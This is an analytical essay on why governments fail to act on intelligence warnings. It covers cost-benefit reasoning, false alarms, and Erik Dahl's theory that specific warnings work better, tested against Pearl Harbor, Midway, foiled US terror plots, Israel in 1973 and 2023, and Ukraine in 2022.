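In the mid-1990s Alexander George, a political scientist at Stanford, and Jane Holl, executive director of the Carnegie Commission on Preventing Deadly Conflict, studied why governments respond late to wars and mass killings that others have warned them about. They called this the warning-response problem. Part of their explanation is that an official who takes a warning seriously has to decide what to do about it, and her options may be expensive, unpopular or inconsistent with a policy she has already defended. It is easier to agree that the danger is real and put off the decision.

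Observers who called the warnings of 2001 "inconvenient" meant much the same thing. Davis writes that before September 2001, senior policymakers complained that periodic warning reports took too little account of the "wrenching shift in defensive resources" that acting on them would require. He also cites a former analyst who had moved to a policy job. She said that officials delay decisions for many reasons, but never because they lack a well-timed intelligence report, and that her old colleagues did not seem to understand this.

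Some of those reasons are errors of judgment. Others are sensible responses to a shortage of money, time or options, and a few make sense for the official but not for the public.

### Certain costs and uncertain benefits

An official who orders a precaution has to pay for it from this year's budget, but it helps only if the danger arrives, and by then someone else may hold her job. The former intelligence officer writing in The Cipher Brief argues that officials who act on a warning that comes to nothing suffer visibly and personally, for example by losing political capital or getting a reputation for crying wolf, while those who ignore a warning that proves right share the blame with their predecessors, their colleagues and the institution. Individuals are sometimes held responsible. Within two weeks of the attack on Pearl Harbor, Washington removed the two senior commanders in Hawaii. But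 both men had been responsible for defending a particular place, and it is harder to single out one person when nobody ordered a general measure.

Whether cost is a good reason to hold back depends on the precaution being considered. Suppose a country has 1,000 large electricity substations, and analysts warn that saboteurs may attack one of them and cause a long blackout. They put the chance at 5% a year and the damage at $100 billion, but they do not know which substation the saboteurs would choose. The expected loss is the chance multiplied by the damage, or $5 billion a year. A precaution that cuts this loss by 40% saves an average of $2 billion a year, so the government can justify spending up to that much on it each year.

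Guards for one substation cost $10 million a year. For $500 million a year, the government could instead keep spare transformers and repair crews ready to shorten a blackout anywhere in the country. Suppose that either guards at the right substation or the spares and crews would cut the loss by 40%.

| Response | Yearly cost | Average yearly saving | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard all 1,000 substations | $10 billion | $2 billion | No |
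| Guard one substation that the analysts have correctly named | $10 million | $2 billion | Yes |
| Spare transformers and repair crews for all substations | $500 million | $2 billion | Yes |

A finance minister who refuses to guard every substation is right, because the guards would cost five times what they save. If the analysts name one substation, guarding it is clearly worth the cost. Even if there were only one chance in a hundred that they had named the right one, guards there would cost $10 million a year and save $20 million on average. A shortlist would also help. If it includes the real target, guarding every substation on it saves more than it costs up to 200 names, where it breaks even.

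The spares and crews pass the test without any of this information, and would still pass if the analysts had overstated the chance of an attack by a factor of three. Officials therefore can't defend the targets one by one on a vague warning, but they can still take general measures. If nobody told an official where the attack would come, that explains why she did not post guards, but not why she did not buy spare transformers.

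Most real decisions are harder than this calculation. Officials seldom have an agreed figure for the probability, saboteurs may switch to something the spares don't cover, and other uses of the same $500 million might save more. But the calculation does show why a minister might refuse to buy the spares even when they are worth the money. At 5% a year, there is an 81% chance that no attack will occur during a four-year term. If none occurs, a minister who buys the spares will have spent $2 billion without any benefit that voters can see.

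### False alarms

Suppose that analysts issue an alert whenever the chance of an attack reaches one in twenty, and that they always estimate this chance correctly. On average, an attack will follow one alert in twenty. An official who receives ten alerts has a 60% chance of seeing only false alarms. If that happens, the analysts will look incompetent to her even though they have made no mistakes. Responding to each alert is still worthwhile if the loss it would prevent in an attack is more than twenty times the cost of the response.

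Designers of alarm systems knowingly accept many false alarms. They set thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible, which *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes as the fail-safe approach. Intelligence analysts have a similar incentive. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner observed in the Los Angeles Times (2005) that people remember intelligence failures vividly and take successes for granted. An analyst who fails to warn of an attack is likely to be criticized for it for years, while one more unnecessary warning does her little harm. One senior policymaker complained to Davis's colleagues in intelligence of a "bureaucratic imperative to warn" to meet weekly deadlines and quotas. Officials who think an alert may have been issued to meet a deadline have good reason to discount it.

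A correct warning can look like a false alarm if it helps to prevent the attack. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts quotes Avi Shlaim's point that if an attacker learns he has lost the advantage of surprise and cancels his plans, the warning will seem to have been wrong. The official may then trust the analysts less because they helped to prevent a war.

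Acting on warnings can be worthwhile even if many are false alarms. In *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (2026), Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues applied machine-learning forecasts to past seismic records from volcanoes and compared the cost of precautions with the losses they might have avoided. At Mount Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, they estimated that acting on the forecasts would have cut losses by about 90% despite 40 false alarms. Each false alarm would have cost little because the authorities only had to close the trails and summit temporarily. But the estimate assumes that precautions are taken in time, and Ardid and colleagues acknowledge that people may become less likely to comply after repeated alerts.

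The best evidence on whether false alarms make people less likely to heed later warnings comes from tornadoes. On average, 75% of US tornado warnings are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that, other things being equal, tornadoes from 1986 onward killed and injured more people in areas of the United States where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. The Christian Science Monitor, in *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, reports that almost 80% of warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, were false in 2011, and that a local forecaster has no doubt the high share of false alarms caused deaths that year.

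Survey results are less consistent. Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action, even though their beliefs about the false-alarm rate bore little relation to the actual rate. *Cry Wolf Effect?*, based on four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern states, also found that residents misjudged the rate, but the actual rate did not predict whether they took shelter. Experiments with drivers are similarly mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which false alarms made drivers less likely to heed a collision warning, and others in which compliance hardly changed.

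False alarms probably make people respond less to later warnings, but how much less is uncertain. None of these studies tested officials. The effect might be stronger for a minister, who hears repeatedly from the same few advisers and can remember who was wrong. But she also has staff who can check the reasoning behind an alert, which might weaken the effect. The evidence about officials is mostly anecdotal. Betts reports that Israel's chief of staff lost credibility after expecting war in May 1973, and could not persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right.

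### Competing demands, missing options and unclear responsibility

Officials also receive more warnings than they can study. Betts, who served briefly as a junior member of the National Security Council staff, writes that even he never had time to read all the intelligence analyses relevant to his work. The president and cabinet have much less time for any one subject. A general warning gets little of their attention because, unlike most crises, it rarely comes with a deadline.

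Existing crises also compete with prevention for money. In *Warning Without Response*, Monnier, Benett and colleagues, who work on preventing armed conflict, write that urgent existing crises make governments and donors less willing to help places that face only abstract "risks." They count more than 60 armed conflicts in 2024 and report that humanitarian agencies were $32 billion short of funds in 2025. They also cite an International Monetary Fund paper that put the return on conflict prevention at $26 to $75 for each dollar spent in countries that had not yet experienced conflict. Even if the true return were a tenth of that, prevention would pay for itself, so poor value cannot fully explain the lack of funding. One likely reason is that donors would be paying for prevention that mostly benefits people in another country.

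Sometimes officials have no acceptable option. Monnier and colleagues point out that an early-warning system may detect the first violence without revealing its causes, which leaves officials unsure what would help. In other places, officials know what to do but have nobody in position to do it. A contributor to The Cipher Brief says that company directors have the same problem, with boards receiving briefings on threats they could not turn into "a Monday morning action item."

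In other cases officials have options but consider them worse than the danger. In October 1964 George Ball, the US under secretary of state, wrote a memorandum warning against a wider war in Vietnam. The Atlantic Monthly later published it under the headline "The Prophecy the President Rejected." Betts and Leslie Gelb argued in a book on the war that presidents and their advisers had been fairly realistic about its prospects but continued because they thought losing South Vietnam would be worse. Telling them again that the war was going badly would have changed little, since they already knew it.

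A warning may also concern several agencies without any one of them being responsible for it. Monnier and colleagues blame ambiguous mandates, institutions that work separately and the lack of clear triggers (agreed levels of danger at which somebody must act). In the invented country, the energy ministry might have to pay $500 million for transformers, while the savings from a shorter blackout would go to hospitals, factories and households. Each ministry could believe the warning and reasonably think another should pay. In the summer of 2001, Rice and her deputy thought coordinating the domestic agencies was someone else's job.

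The Cipher Brief's contributor later led a corporate intelligence team that warned his company about the invasion of Ukraine, and the company moved its people before the invasion began. Governments had the same warning but held back their strongest measures. The case shows, as he argues, that inaction is avoidable, but the company had an easier decision. It could relocate its staff without anyone's permission and send them back if no invasion came. Governments considering sanctions and arms shipments had to persuade their allies and could not be sure how Russia would react.

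### Distrust and fixed beliefs

An official may accept that a type of danger exists but distrust the people who say it is growing. She may suspect them of exaggerating to protect themselves or to get a larger budget. In 1941 Stalin suspected that Britain was warning him of a German attack in order to draw him into the war. American policymakers have had milder doubts. Davis recalls that around 1980 a CIA deputy director said his analysts knew how every government in the world worked except their own. An official who thinks this of her analysts may believe their account of a foreign threat but ignore their suggestions about how to respond.

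Officials find it harder to trust a warning when experts disagree about it. Betts notes that leaders who are not experts have difficulty choosing between specialists with opposing views. One of the specialists may be right, but the leader has no independent way to tell which, and the adviser who recommends waiting is offering the easier option.

Officials can also explain away evidence that ought to change their beliefs. Most signs of a coming attack are ambiguous. Troops near a border may be preparing to invade, exercising, or trying to win concessions, so an official who expects no war can find an explanation that fits her view. Suppose she puts the chance of an attack at 5%, and then sees five independent signs, each 1.5 times as likely if an attack is coming as if it is not. Together they should raise her estimate to about 29%. But if she dismisses each sign as it arrives because it has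 another plausible explanation, her estimate stays at 5%.

Betts (1982), in *Surprise Attack*, mostly blames this kind of disbelief. He reviews cases from the German conquests of 1940 to the Arab-Israeli wars and argues that surprise attacks succeed because political leaders do not believe the warnings, not because intelligence services fail to give them. Stalin had abundant warning of the German invasion, but thought he could avert it by not taking defensive measures that might provoke Hitler. Taking the threat more seriously therefore gave him more reason to hold back.

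Betts's thesis applies less directly to officials who accept a general warning. They believe it, but perhaps not fully, as the 9/11 Commission concluded about officials' view of al-Qaeda. Betts's 1978 article cites work by John Steinbruner, who studied how governments make decisions, that helps explain this. Steinbruner found support in cognitive theory for the idea that people under uncertainty keep conflicting values apart instead of weighing them against each other, and may even deny that the values conflict. A minister can then sincerely say that she takes sabotage seriously and that she will not raise electricity prices, without ever considering the two together.

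### Reasonable inaction and error

Some of these reasons justify holding back. An official may have compared the warning with others and found a better use for the money. Every available response may cost more than it is likely to save, or may make an attack more likely. Stalin had some reason to hold back, because military preparations sometimes do provoke an opponent, but he misjudged Hitler.

Other reasons for holding back are mistakes in weighing costs and benefits. Officials are wrong to reject a cheap general measure because guarding every target would be too expensive, or to count nineteen false alarms without considering what the twentieth alert might prevent. Some decisions also serve the official but harm the public. A minister who refuses to buy transformers because she will probably leave office before any attack understands the odds, so better analysis would not change her mind,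 but different incentives might.

Waiting for more detail is the hardest case to judge. It can be sensible, because guards cost much less once analysts have narrowed the list of targets. But it works only if the details are likely to arrive in time. Guards can reach a substation in a day, but transformers may take years to build, so an official who waits for a tactical warning before ordering transformers has in effect decided to do without them. James Wirtz writes in *The key to intelligence success* that officials who receive a general assessment sometimes prefer to see what develops, and that by the time the situation is clear, it is generally too late to act effectively. Copple thinks the military's category of "unambiguous" warning encourages such delay by giving policymakers a false sense of security.

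The economist Thomas Schelling made a similar observation about Pearl Harbor. In a foreword quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), he wrote of people's inability to rise to the occasion "until they are sure it is the occasion." SKMurphy connects this with the passengers and crew of United Flight 93 on September 11, who fought back after learning what had happened to the other hijacked planes. Crews had previously expected hijackers to want hostages. Once the people on board knew otherwise, they acted quickly, but by then they had only desperate options left.

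### Is some failure unavoidable?

Betts argued in 1978 that no reorganization will end intelligence failures, because the evidence will always be ambiguous, analysts will always be ambivalent about it, and reforms weaken as the memory of the last disaster fades. He also regards intelligence failure and policy failure as inseparable, because leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. The usual remedies also cause problems. If analysts always present the worst case, officials face more alarms and higher spending. If an agency appoints a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view, colleagues soon learn to discount what that person says.

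Betts found an example in the reforms proposed after the 1973 Middle East war. Israel's intelligence service had failed to foresee the attack, and Shlaim listed six changes that might help, such as a central unit to evaluate intelligence and more autonomy for civilian agencies. Betts matched each with something the United States already had, yet American intelligence had also failed to predict the war.

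Betts developed the argument in his 2007 book *Enemies of Intelligence*. In a review for the CIA's journal, Nicholas Dujmovic (2007) explains that Betts divides the causes of failure into three kinds of enemies. Outside enemies are foreign adversaries, innocent enemies include negligence and gaps in coverage, and inherent enemies are limits of the human mind and of intelligence work itself. Some of these limits are trade-offs, in which fixing one fault makes another worse. For example, agencies must share information so that someone can connect it, but they must also restrict it to protect their sources and investigations, as the CIA did with the August 2001 article. Betts also holds that failures occur more often among the officials who use intelligence than among the analysts who produce it. Reforms of the intelligence agencies therefore do not address most of the problem.

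Betts is arguing against expecting perfection, but he does not oppose all reform. According to *In Print* (2007), from the Federation of American Scientists, he writes that "the best of intelligence systems will have big failures," and recommends incremental changes over radical ones. Davis is more hopeful about reform. He proposes involving policymakers in choosing the subjects of warnings and the indicators to watch, so that they will recognize their own reasoning when they receive a warning. He answers "Probably not" to the question of whether this would eliminate inconvenient warnings, but he expects it to make them less frequent.

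Small improvements can be valuable when the stakes are high. In the invented country, the spares and crews save $2 billion in an average year and cost $500 million, for a net gain of $1.5 billion. A reform that made the government just ten percentage points more likely to adopt them would be worth $150 million a year, though critics could still point to plenty of failures. Betts's view that some disasters will always get through is compatible with the reformers' view that there could be fewer of them. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, traces much of the scholarship on intelligence to the tension between these views. Scholars assume that accurate signals are always present before a major failure, which encourages them to look for ways to use those signals, but they also assume that failures will continue.

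The first of those assumptions may be distorted by hindsight. Roberta Wohlstetter, whose 1962 study of Pearl Harbor has shaped most later work on surprise, pointed out that signals look clear only after the event, when people know which ones to pick out from the irrelevant reports. Christoph Meyer, a professor of international politics, had a similar doubt about the claim that governments routinely ignore excellent warnings of war. He asked whether scholars had exaggerated the quality of the warnings and underestimated how hard it is for officials to know whom to believe, according to King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019). Investigators mostly collect warnings about the disaster they are studying, but to judge Bush's response to the August 2001 article fairly, one would also need to know how many other warnings he received that summer, how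 serious they sounded and how many of them came to nothing.

Dujmovic agrees with Betts that analysts can be wrong for the right reasons, and that accuracy alone does not make a judgment sound. The same standard should apply to officials. The minister in the invented country would be right to buy the transformers even if no attack came, and right to refuse to guard all 1,000 substations even if saboteurs destroyed one. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, objects more broadly to sorting warnings into successes and failures, since a government may handle one part of a warning well and another badly.

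Inaction can also look wise in hindsight. Ardid and colleagues estimated that precautionary closures at Mount Ruapehu in New Zealand would cut expected losses by more than 40%. But the volcano had only two minor eruptions in the period they studied, and neither hurt anyone. By the end of that period, the closures would have cost more than doing nothing. The researchers attribute this to favorable timing, because an eruption at the height of the ski season could have been deadly. Betts repeats a story about a man who worked in the British Foreign Office's research department from 1903 to 1950. The man said that colleagues had come to him every year predicting war, that he had told them each time they were mistaken, and that he had been wrong only twice.

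## Do more specific warnings work better?

In her 1962 study of Pearl Harbor, Roberta Wohlstetter tried to explain why the attack surprised the United States when it knew so much about Japan. She distinguished signals, which point to what an enemy is about to do, from noise, the irrelevant, mistaken and contradictory reports that arrive with them. In her account, officials had the warnings but could not pick them out from the noise. The signals in 1941 included decoded Japanese cables and ship movements, but "there was as much noise as there were significant sounds," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study*.

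If she was right, governments should get better at sorting the information they already have. Many investigators have reached similar conclusions. The official report quoted in the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* concluded that, with more imagination, someone should have identified the base as a likely target. After September 11, critics complained that the agencies had failed to "connect the dots." Wirtz's proposed "first law of intelligence failure" is that after every surprise attack, investigators find that intelligence about it was already in the intelligence system.

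Erik Dahl, a former navy intelligence officer who teaches at the Naval Postgraduate School, thinks the most useful intelligence was usually missing before surprise attacks. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), he argues that governments prevent attacks when their agencies acquire precise, tactical intelligence and their officials are willing to listen and act on it. Strategic warning alone seldom creates enough urgency. In an earlier Belfer Center policy brief, *Preventing Terrorist Attacks* (2008), he wrote that neither more imagination nor better strategic intelligence would prevent future disasters.

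Dahl illustrates this argument with the 1998 bombings of the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. According to Herman Reinhold's review of the book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, intelligence officials knew beforehand that the enemy was hostile, but decisionmakers needed specific warnings to convince them to act. If Dahl is right, a general warning such as the August 2001 brief was unlikely to achieve much, whoever received it.

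### Pearl Harbor and Midway

Dahl tests his theory by comparing failures with successes. For military attacks, he compares Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later, two cases that Levite (1987) also examined in *Intelligence and Strategic Surprise*. He looks more briefly at nine other cases, from the outbreak of the Korean War to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. For terrorism, he compares two failures, the embassy bombings and September 11, with a plot against New York landmarks that the FBI broke up in 1993. In each case he asks how precise the intelligence was and how receptive the decisionmakers were.

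American commanders had several general warnings before Pearl Harbor. Copple notes that in US war games, the team playing Japan opened with a carrier raid on the base. In December 1940 Rear Admiral Claude Bloch, who commanded the naval forces in Hawaii, told navy leaders that Japan's first attack would probably be an air strike there. By October 1941, navy intelligence expected Japan to start a war somewhere, probably in early December.

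The commanders did not know where Japan would attack. The war warning of November 27 described Japanese forces as ready to move "in any direction," and navy analysts in Hawaii expected them to attack Malaya. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Three Missed Tactical Warnings That Could Have Made a Difference*, US radio intelligence lost track of the Japanese carriers after November 17. Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the fleet, did not tell his army counterpart, General Walter Short, that they were missing. Kimmel's intelligence officer, Edward Layton, assumed that the silent carriers were still in home waters.

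The intelligence before Midway was much better. Station Hypo, the navy's code-breaking unit in Hawaii under Commander Joseph Rochefort, could read only a small part of the messages it intercepted in the Japanese naval code JN-25. But by the spring of 1942, its daily assessments pointed to a major operation in the central Pacific and the Aleutians, according to Station HYPO's *The Battle of Midway* (2025). The analysts reconstructed the Japanese grid map and concluded that the target, "AF," was Midway. To check, the navy had the base broadcast a false report that its water plant had broken down. The code-breakers soon read a Japanese message saying that AF was short of water.

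Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had replaced Kimmel, still had to choose between Rochefort's team and a rival group of navy intelligence officers. *The Inside Story of the Battle of Midway* (Safford 2020) records an argument for preparing even without certainty. If the fleet got ready for an attack on June 3 and none came, the navy might look silly, but its ships would have time to refuel and return to their stations. If the Japanese struck and the fleet was unprepared, it would be another Pearl Harbor, and the navy would have no excuse. Nimitz sided with Rochefort. Task Force 16, which the navy had recalled from the South Pacific, sailed for Midway on May 28. The carrier *Yorktown* was repaired by May 30 and joined the task force at sea on June 2. Japan lost four carriers in the battle that followed.

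The comparison fits Dahl's theory, but it cannot show which condition mattered more, because both changed between December and June. His reviewers also describe his conclusion differently. Burkett (2017), a CIA historian, writes that Dahl blames Pearl Harbor on a failure to collect enough specific intelligence. Reinhold says Dahl blames both the missing intelligence and the officials' poor reaction to what they had. Jamie Sculerati, in another review for Strategic Studies Quarterly, reports that in Dahl's account information was available, analyzed and presented before both battles, and that the major difference was whether commanders were receptive. An essay on the website E-International Relations, citing Dahl's other work on Pearl Harbor, classifies most of the warnings before the attack as strategic but several as tactical.

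Safford's account suggests another difference. Preparing for Midway was a small burden compared with losing it, and Nimitz could reverse the decision within days. A commander in that position might reasonably act on intelligence that would not justify a more burdensome or permanent measure.

### The plots that failed

Dahl's evidence on terrorism covers many more cases. In *The Plots that Failed* (2011), he used press reports, government statements and court records to collect 176 unsuccessful plots and attacks against American targets between 1987 and October 2010. He counted a plot as unsuccessful if nobody carried it out, or if the attack killed none of its targets and caused no significant destruction. The appendix to his 2013 book extends the list through 2012, for a total of 227 cases.

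The plotters attempted 15 of the 176 plots and failed, and they called off nine others. Dahl could not determine why another 24 failed. Police, intelligence services or other outsiders stopped the remaining 128, and for these he recorded what had helped to stop them.

| What helped to stop the plot | Domestic plots (89) | Overseas plots (39) |
|---|---|---|
| Informants, undercover agents or tips from the public | 66 | 14 |
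| Intelligence or security operations abroad | 7 | 22 |
| Intercepted communications | 11 | 6 |
| Interrogation of detainees | 7 | 4 |
| Chance encounters with police | 8 | 1 |
| Other police work | 6 | 2 |
| Public threats by the plotters | 5 | 0 |

Some plots appear in more than one row. Human sources helped to stop 74% of the domestic plots. Most of these sources were informants or members of the public, not spies inside foreign terrorist groups. Dahl concludes that authorities usually stop an attack because they learned precisely what the plotters were doing, and seldom because an analyst pieced together scattered clues.

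One of his examples is a plot to attack the Fort Dix army base in New Jersey. In January 2006 several men took a videotape to an electronics store to be copied onto DVD. A clerk saw them on the tape chanting and firing what he thought were automatic rifles. He wasn't sure whether it was serious, but the next day he called the police, who passed the tape to state officials and the FBI. The FBI placed two informants in the group and watched it for 15 months. In May 2007 agents arrested the men after two of them tried to buy machine guns. A jury convicted five men of conspiring to kill military personnel.

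Dahl's categories record where the information came from. The theory depends on how much detail officials had and how willing they were to listen, and these numbers measure neither. An informant may supply the date and target of an attack, or only the name of somebody who talks about violence.

The list may also overstate how many attacks the authorities prevented. Another of Dahl's case studies concerns six Yemeni-Americans from Lackawanna, New York, who had trained at an al-Qaeda camp in 2001 and had met Bin Ladin. When the FBI arrested them in September 2002, they were not plotting anything, and investigators found no firm evidence that they intended to. Stopping people who might have become attackers may be valuable, but it is weak evidence that precise warning prevents attacks.

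### What the foiled plots leave out

Dahl acknowledges that he studied only unsuccessful plots. He therefore cannot tell whether informants and tips were just as common in the plots that succeeded.

Suppose that another 40 domestic plots had succeeded, besides the 89 that outsiders stopped. If human sources had reported on four of those 40, the authorities would have stopped 94% of the plots with a human source and only 39% of the others. If human sources had reported on 30 of them, the figures would be about 69% and 70%, and the sources would appear to have made no difference. Dahl's count of 66 plots with a human source, out of the 89 stopped, would be the same in both cases.

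A later Stanford project avoids this problem by comparing failed, foiled, completed and successful attacks. It covers 121 jihadist plots in the United States and 314 in selected allied countries between 1993 and 2017, according to Stanford FSI's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States*. Dahl has also continued counting, and *Assessing the Effectiveness of the Department of Homeland Security* documents 230 unsuccessful attacks or plots in the United States since September 11. The added cases make Dahl's list more useful, but the bias remains because they are also unsuccessful plots.

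The list probably also undercounts the successes of general measures. An arrest leaves a court record, but a plotter who sees a guarded entrance and gives up may leave no trace. Dahl remarks that canceled plots are rare, or at least that people rarely hear about them. If airport screening forces a bomber to use a less reliable device and it fails, the case is counted as a failed attempt rather than as a success for screening. Strategic warning mainly produces general measures like these, so a study of foiled plots is a poor way to measure its benefits.

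The book's choice of case studies raises a similar concern. Sculerati notes that it leaves out two terrorist attacks on military targets, the Khobar Towers bombing in Saudi Arabia in 1996 and the attack on the USS *Cole* in 2000. Including them would have helped separate the effect of a warning's specificity from the effect of the recipient's profession. Military commanders are used to uncertainty and may accept incomplete information from a source they trust, whereas law enforcement officials have to build a case for court and often set ambiguous information aside. Police may therefore need more specific warnings than military commanders do before they act.

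### When is a warning specific enough?

Burkett raises a more basic objection. When policymakers reject a warning, he writes, Dahl insists that it must have lacked clarity or specificity. This makes the theory very hard to disprove, because whether officials acted on a warning decides whether it counts as specific enough.

Dahl anticipated part of this criticism, conceding that he might seem to expect too much of intelligence agencies and to let decisionmakers off too easily. He answered that a successful surprise attack does the same harm whether or not the analysts "called it right." That is a good reason for analysts to care how officials receive their work, but it gives us no way to recognize an adequate warning before we know whether officials acted on it.

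In a fair test, raters would judge each warning's specificity from its text, preferably without knowing the outcome. Other raters could judge the official's receptivity from evidence that predates the decision, such as whether the official met regularly with analysts or had acted on their earlier advice.

Ikani separates the two in another way, by rating the quality of the analysis, the communication of the warning and the receptivity of decisionmakers independently. Officials count as receptive if they take the warning seriously and judge it on its substance, even if they don't follow the analysts' advice. These ratings still require judgment, but a precise warning that officials ignored would count as a good warning that was poorly received.

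Copple cites work by Douglas Borer, Stephen Twining and Burkett, who argue that US intelligence gave unambiguous warning of the Korean War, the Tet Offensive in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In their view, presidents and defense leaders did not widely recognize these warnings because they were pursuing other policies, some of which contradicted the warnings. If they are right, more specific warnings might not have helped.

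Dahl's theory also barely addresses officials who have no good response. An official can believe a precise warning and still have no way to stop the attack. Reinhold asks what the United States, given its problems in Vietnam, could have done to prevent the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, even if President Lyndon Johnson's administration had paid more attention to the warnings.

### Where the willingness to listen came from

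Dahl's two main examples of success both came soon after disasters. The Battle of Midway took place six months after Pearl Harbor. A few months after the World Trade Center bombing of February 1993, the FBI arrested a group that intended to bomb the United Nations headquarters, the Lincoln and Holland Tunnels and other New York landmarks. An informant had joined the group, and agents caught the men mixing fuel and fertilizer at a safehouse in Queens.

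In the Belfer Center brief, Dahl points out that the agencies that stopped this plot had failed to prevent the February bombing. Because of that bombing, they looked for other extremist groups, and senior officials were more willing to listen to what they found. Pearl Harbor had similar effects. The navy's code-breakers in Hawaii worked even harder after the attack, and the National WWII Museum writes that Rochefort felt personally responsible for missing it.

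In both cases, a disaster helped produce the two conditions in Dahl's theory. It made officials more receptive by convincing them that a general danger was real, and it gave their agencies a reason to search for specific details. A strategic warning that officials fully believed might have had some of the same effects, as Davis's account implies.

The Lackawanna case shows how much the response to a specific tip can depend on whether officials believe in the general danger. An anonymous letter named eight men who had supposedly attended an al-Qaeda camp, and the FBI began watching them as early as June 2001. But concern about them grew only after September 11, although the letter was no more specific then than before.

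The Fort Dix case suggests the same thing. The clerk's tip about a suspicious videotape gave no target, date or plan. The FBI obtained those details through a 15-month investigation, which it was willing to conduct because it already considered homegrown terrorism a serious danger. In the summer of 2001, by contrast, FBI headquarters gave little priority to the Phoenix memo or the Minneapolis office's reports on Moussaoui.

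One of Dahl's own examples also involves more analysis than his theory suggests. In 2009 British officials intercepted emails between a British citizen and an al-Qaeda facilitator in Pakistan. The facilitator had also been exchanging emails with Najibullah Zazi, an airport shuttle driver in Colorado who was planning to bomb the New York subway. Investigators had to trace the link from the British suspect to Zazi, which is close to what critics mean by "connecting the dots". Collecting the emails made this possible, so collection and analysis both mattered.

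Dahl could reply that in most of these cases an attack created the urgency after analysts' reports had failed to, and the record before September 11 supports him. His evidence makes a persuasive case that written strategic warnings rarely stop a particular plot by themselves. It makes a much weaker case that better strategic warning would make little difference, because officials' belief in a general danger influenced which leads their agencies looked for and followed up.

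### Israel in 1973 and 2023

Before the October 1973 war, Israel had extensive evidence of Egyptian preparations. Israel's plans assumed 48 hours of unambiguous warning, enough time to call up the reserves and move them to the border. Copple explains that Israeli intelligence was looking for that warning in the wrong place.

Israeli analysts informally held a set of assumptions, known as "the Concept," that Egypt would not go to war until it had long-range aircraft and enough Scud missiles to deter a deep Israeli counterattack. Egyptian doctrine also called for a war to begin with heavy bombing, so the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, watched the airfields. He believed that Egypt's air force could not carry out such an attack before the winter of 1973. But Egypt had concluded that its air force would suffer unacceptable losses, so it planned to send ground troops across the Suez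 Canal first.

Egypt also gave the Israelis a harmless explanation for what they could see. It had held exercises near the canal every year since the late 1960s, so that troop movements there would seem routine. About a week before the war, Egypt announced that it was mobilizing four divisions of reservists for the annual exercise. Two days before the attack, it announced that it was releasing 20,000 of them. More reports of troops near the canal did not help much, because troops would have been there whether Egypt was preparing for an exercise or an attack.

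Israel's leaders had other reasons to hesitate. According to Ikani, they feared that mobilizing could encourage Egypt and Syria to prepare for war and would damage the Israeli economy. The false alarm in May had also made another call-up harder to justify. Early on October 6, an Egyptian informant, Ashraf Marwan, warned the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that war would begin that day. Israel ordered a partial call-up that morning, but the attack came in the afternoon, long before most reservists could reach the front.

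The last-minute response supports Dahl's view, since a precise warning led to action. But the war also shows the danger of waiting for a precise warning. Israel's plan needed two days of clear notice, and Egypt deliberately kept its preparations ambiguous until less than two days before the attack.

Israel's intelligence services obtained a Hamas attack plan, known as Jericho Wall, more than a year before the attack of October 7, 2023. Copple reports that Israeli officials dismissed the plan as "aspirational" and "totally imaginative." They thought it was beyond Hamas's abilities, and that fear of Israel's response would deter the group anyway. In the attack, Hamas fired thousands of rockets, sent in fighters by paraglider and broke through the barrier around Gaza.

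The plan identified the attacker, the target and the method. It gave no date, but the officials mainly doubted that Hamas could carry it out or would choose to. A more detailed plan might even have seemed more fanciful to them, because it would have described a more ambitious operation. They needed evidence about Hamas's abilities and intentions, such as signs that its fighters were rehearsing the steps in the plan.

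After the 1973 war, an Israeli commission of inquiry recommended more room for diverse and dissenting views among intelligence analysts. Copple argues that the same institutional faults had returned by 2023.

These cases are consistent with Dahl's view that precise intelligence works only if officials are receptive, but they show that specific warnings do not reliably make officials receptive. They also suggest distinguishing details about an attack from evidence that the enemy intends to carry it out, because an analyst can have many details and very little evidence of intent.

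### Ukraine in 2022

The warnings before Russia's invasion of Ukraine come closer to a fair test of receptivity, because several governments received much the same message. Ikani reports that US intelligence described what was coming "in extraordinary detail," and that the Biden administration fully accepted it. The French and German governments remained unconvinced, and the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began.

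Ikani attributes much of the doubt in Paris and Berlin to the US government's record. US agencies had been wrong about Iraq's weapons two decades earlier, and the fall of Kabul had surprised the United States only months before the warning. A French insider recalled that his colleagues did not consider American intelligence naturally reliable and thought it "prone to political manipulation." On this evidence, the warning failed in both capitals partly because it came from the United States.

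The comparison is imperfect because Washington knew exactly where its information came from, while its allies may have had to take some of it on trust. Two readers can therefore receive the same details, but one can have better grounds to believe them. The governments also had different relations with Moscow and different policies to protect. Even so, it is hard to blame the disagreement on vagueness when the same warnings convinced Washington.

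Ikani calls the American warning a success because the Biden administration received, understood and accepted it, even though the warning did not stop the invasion.

### Planning without unambiguous warning

Specific warnings may work better when they arrive in time and officials believe them, but Copple argues in the US Army War College's journal that military planners should not count on this. She says it is increasingly common in Washington, below the most senior ranks, to assume that unambiguous warning will always come early enough for final preparations.

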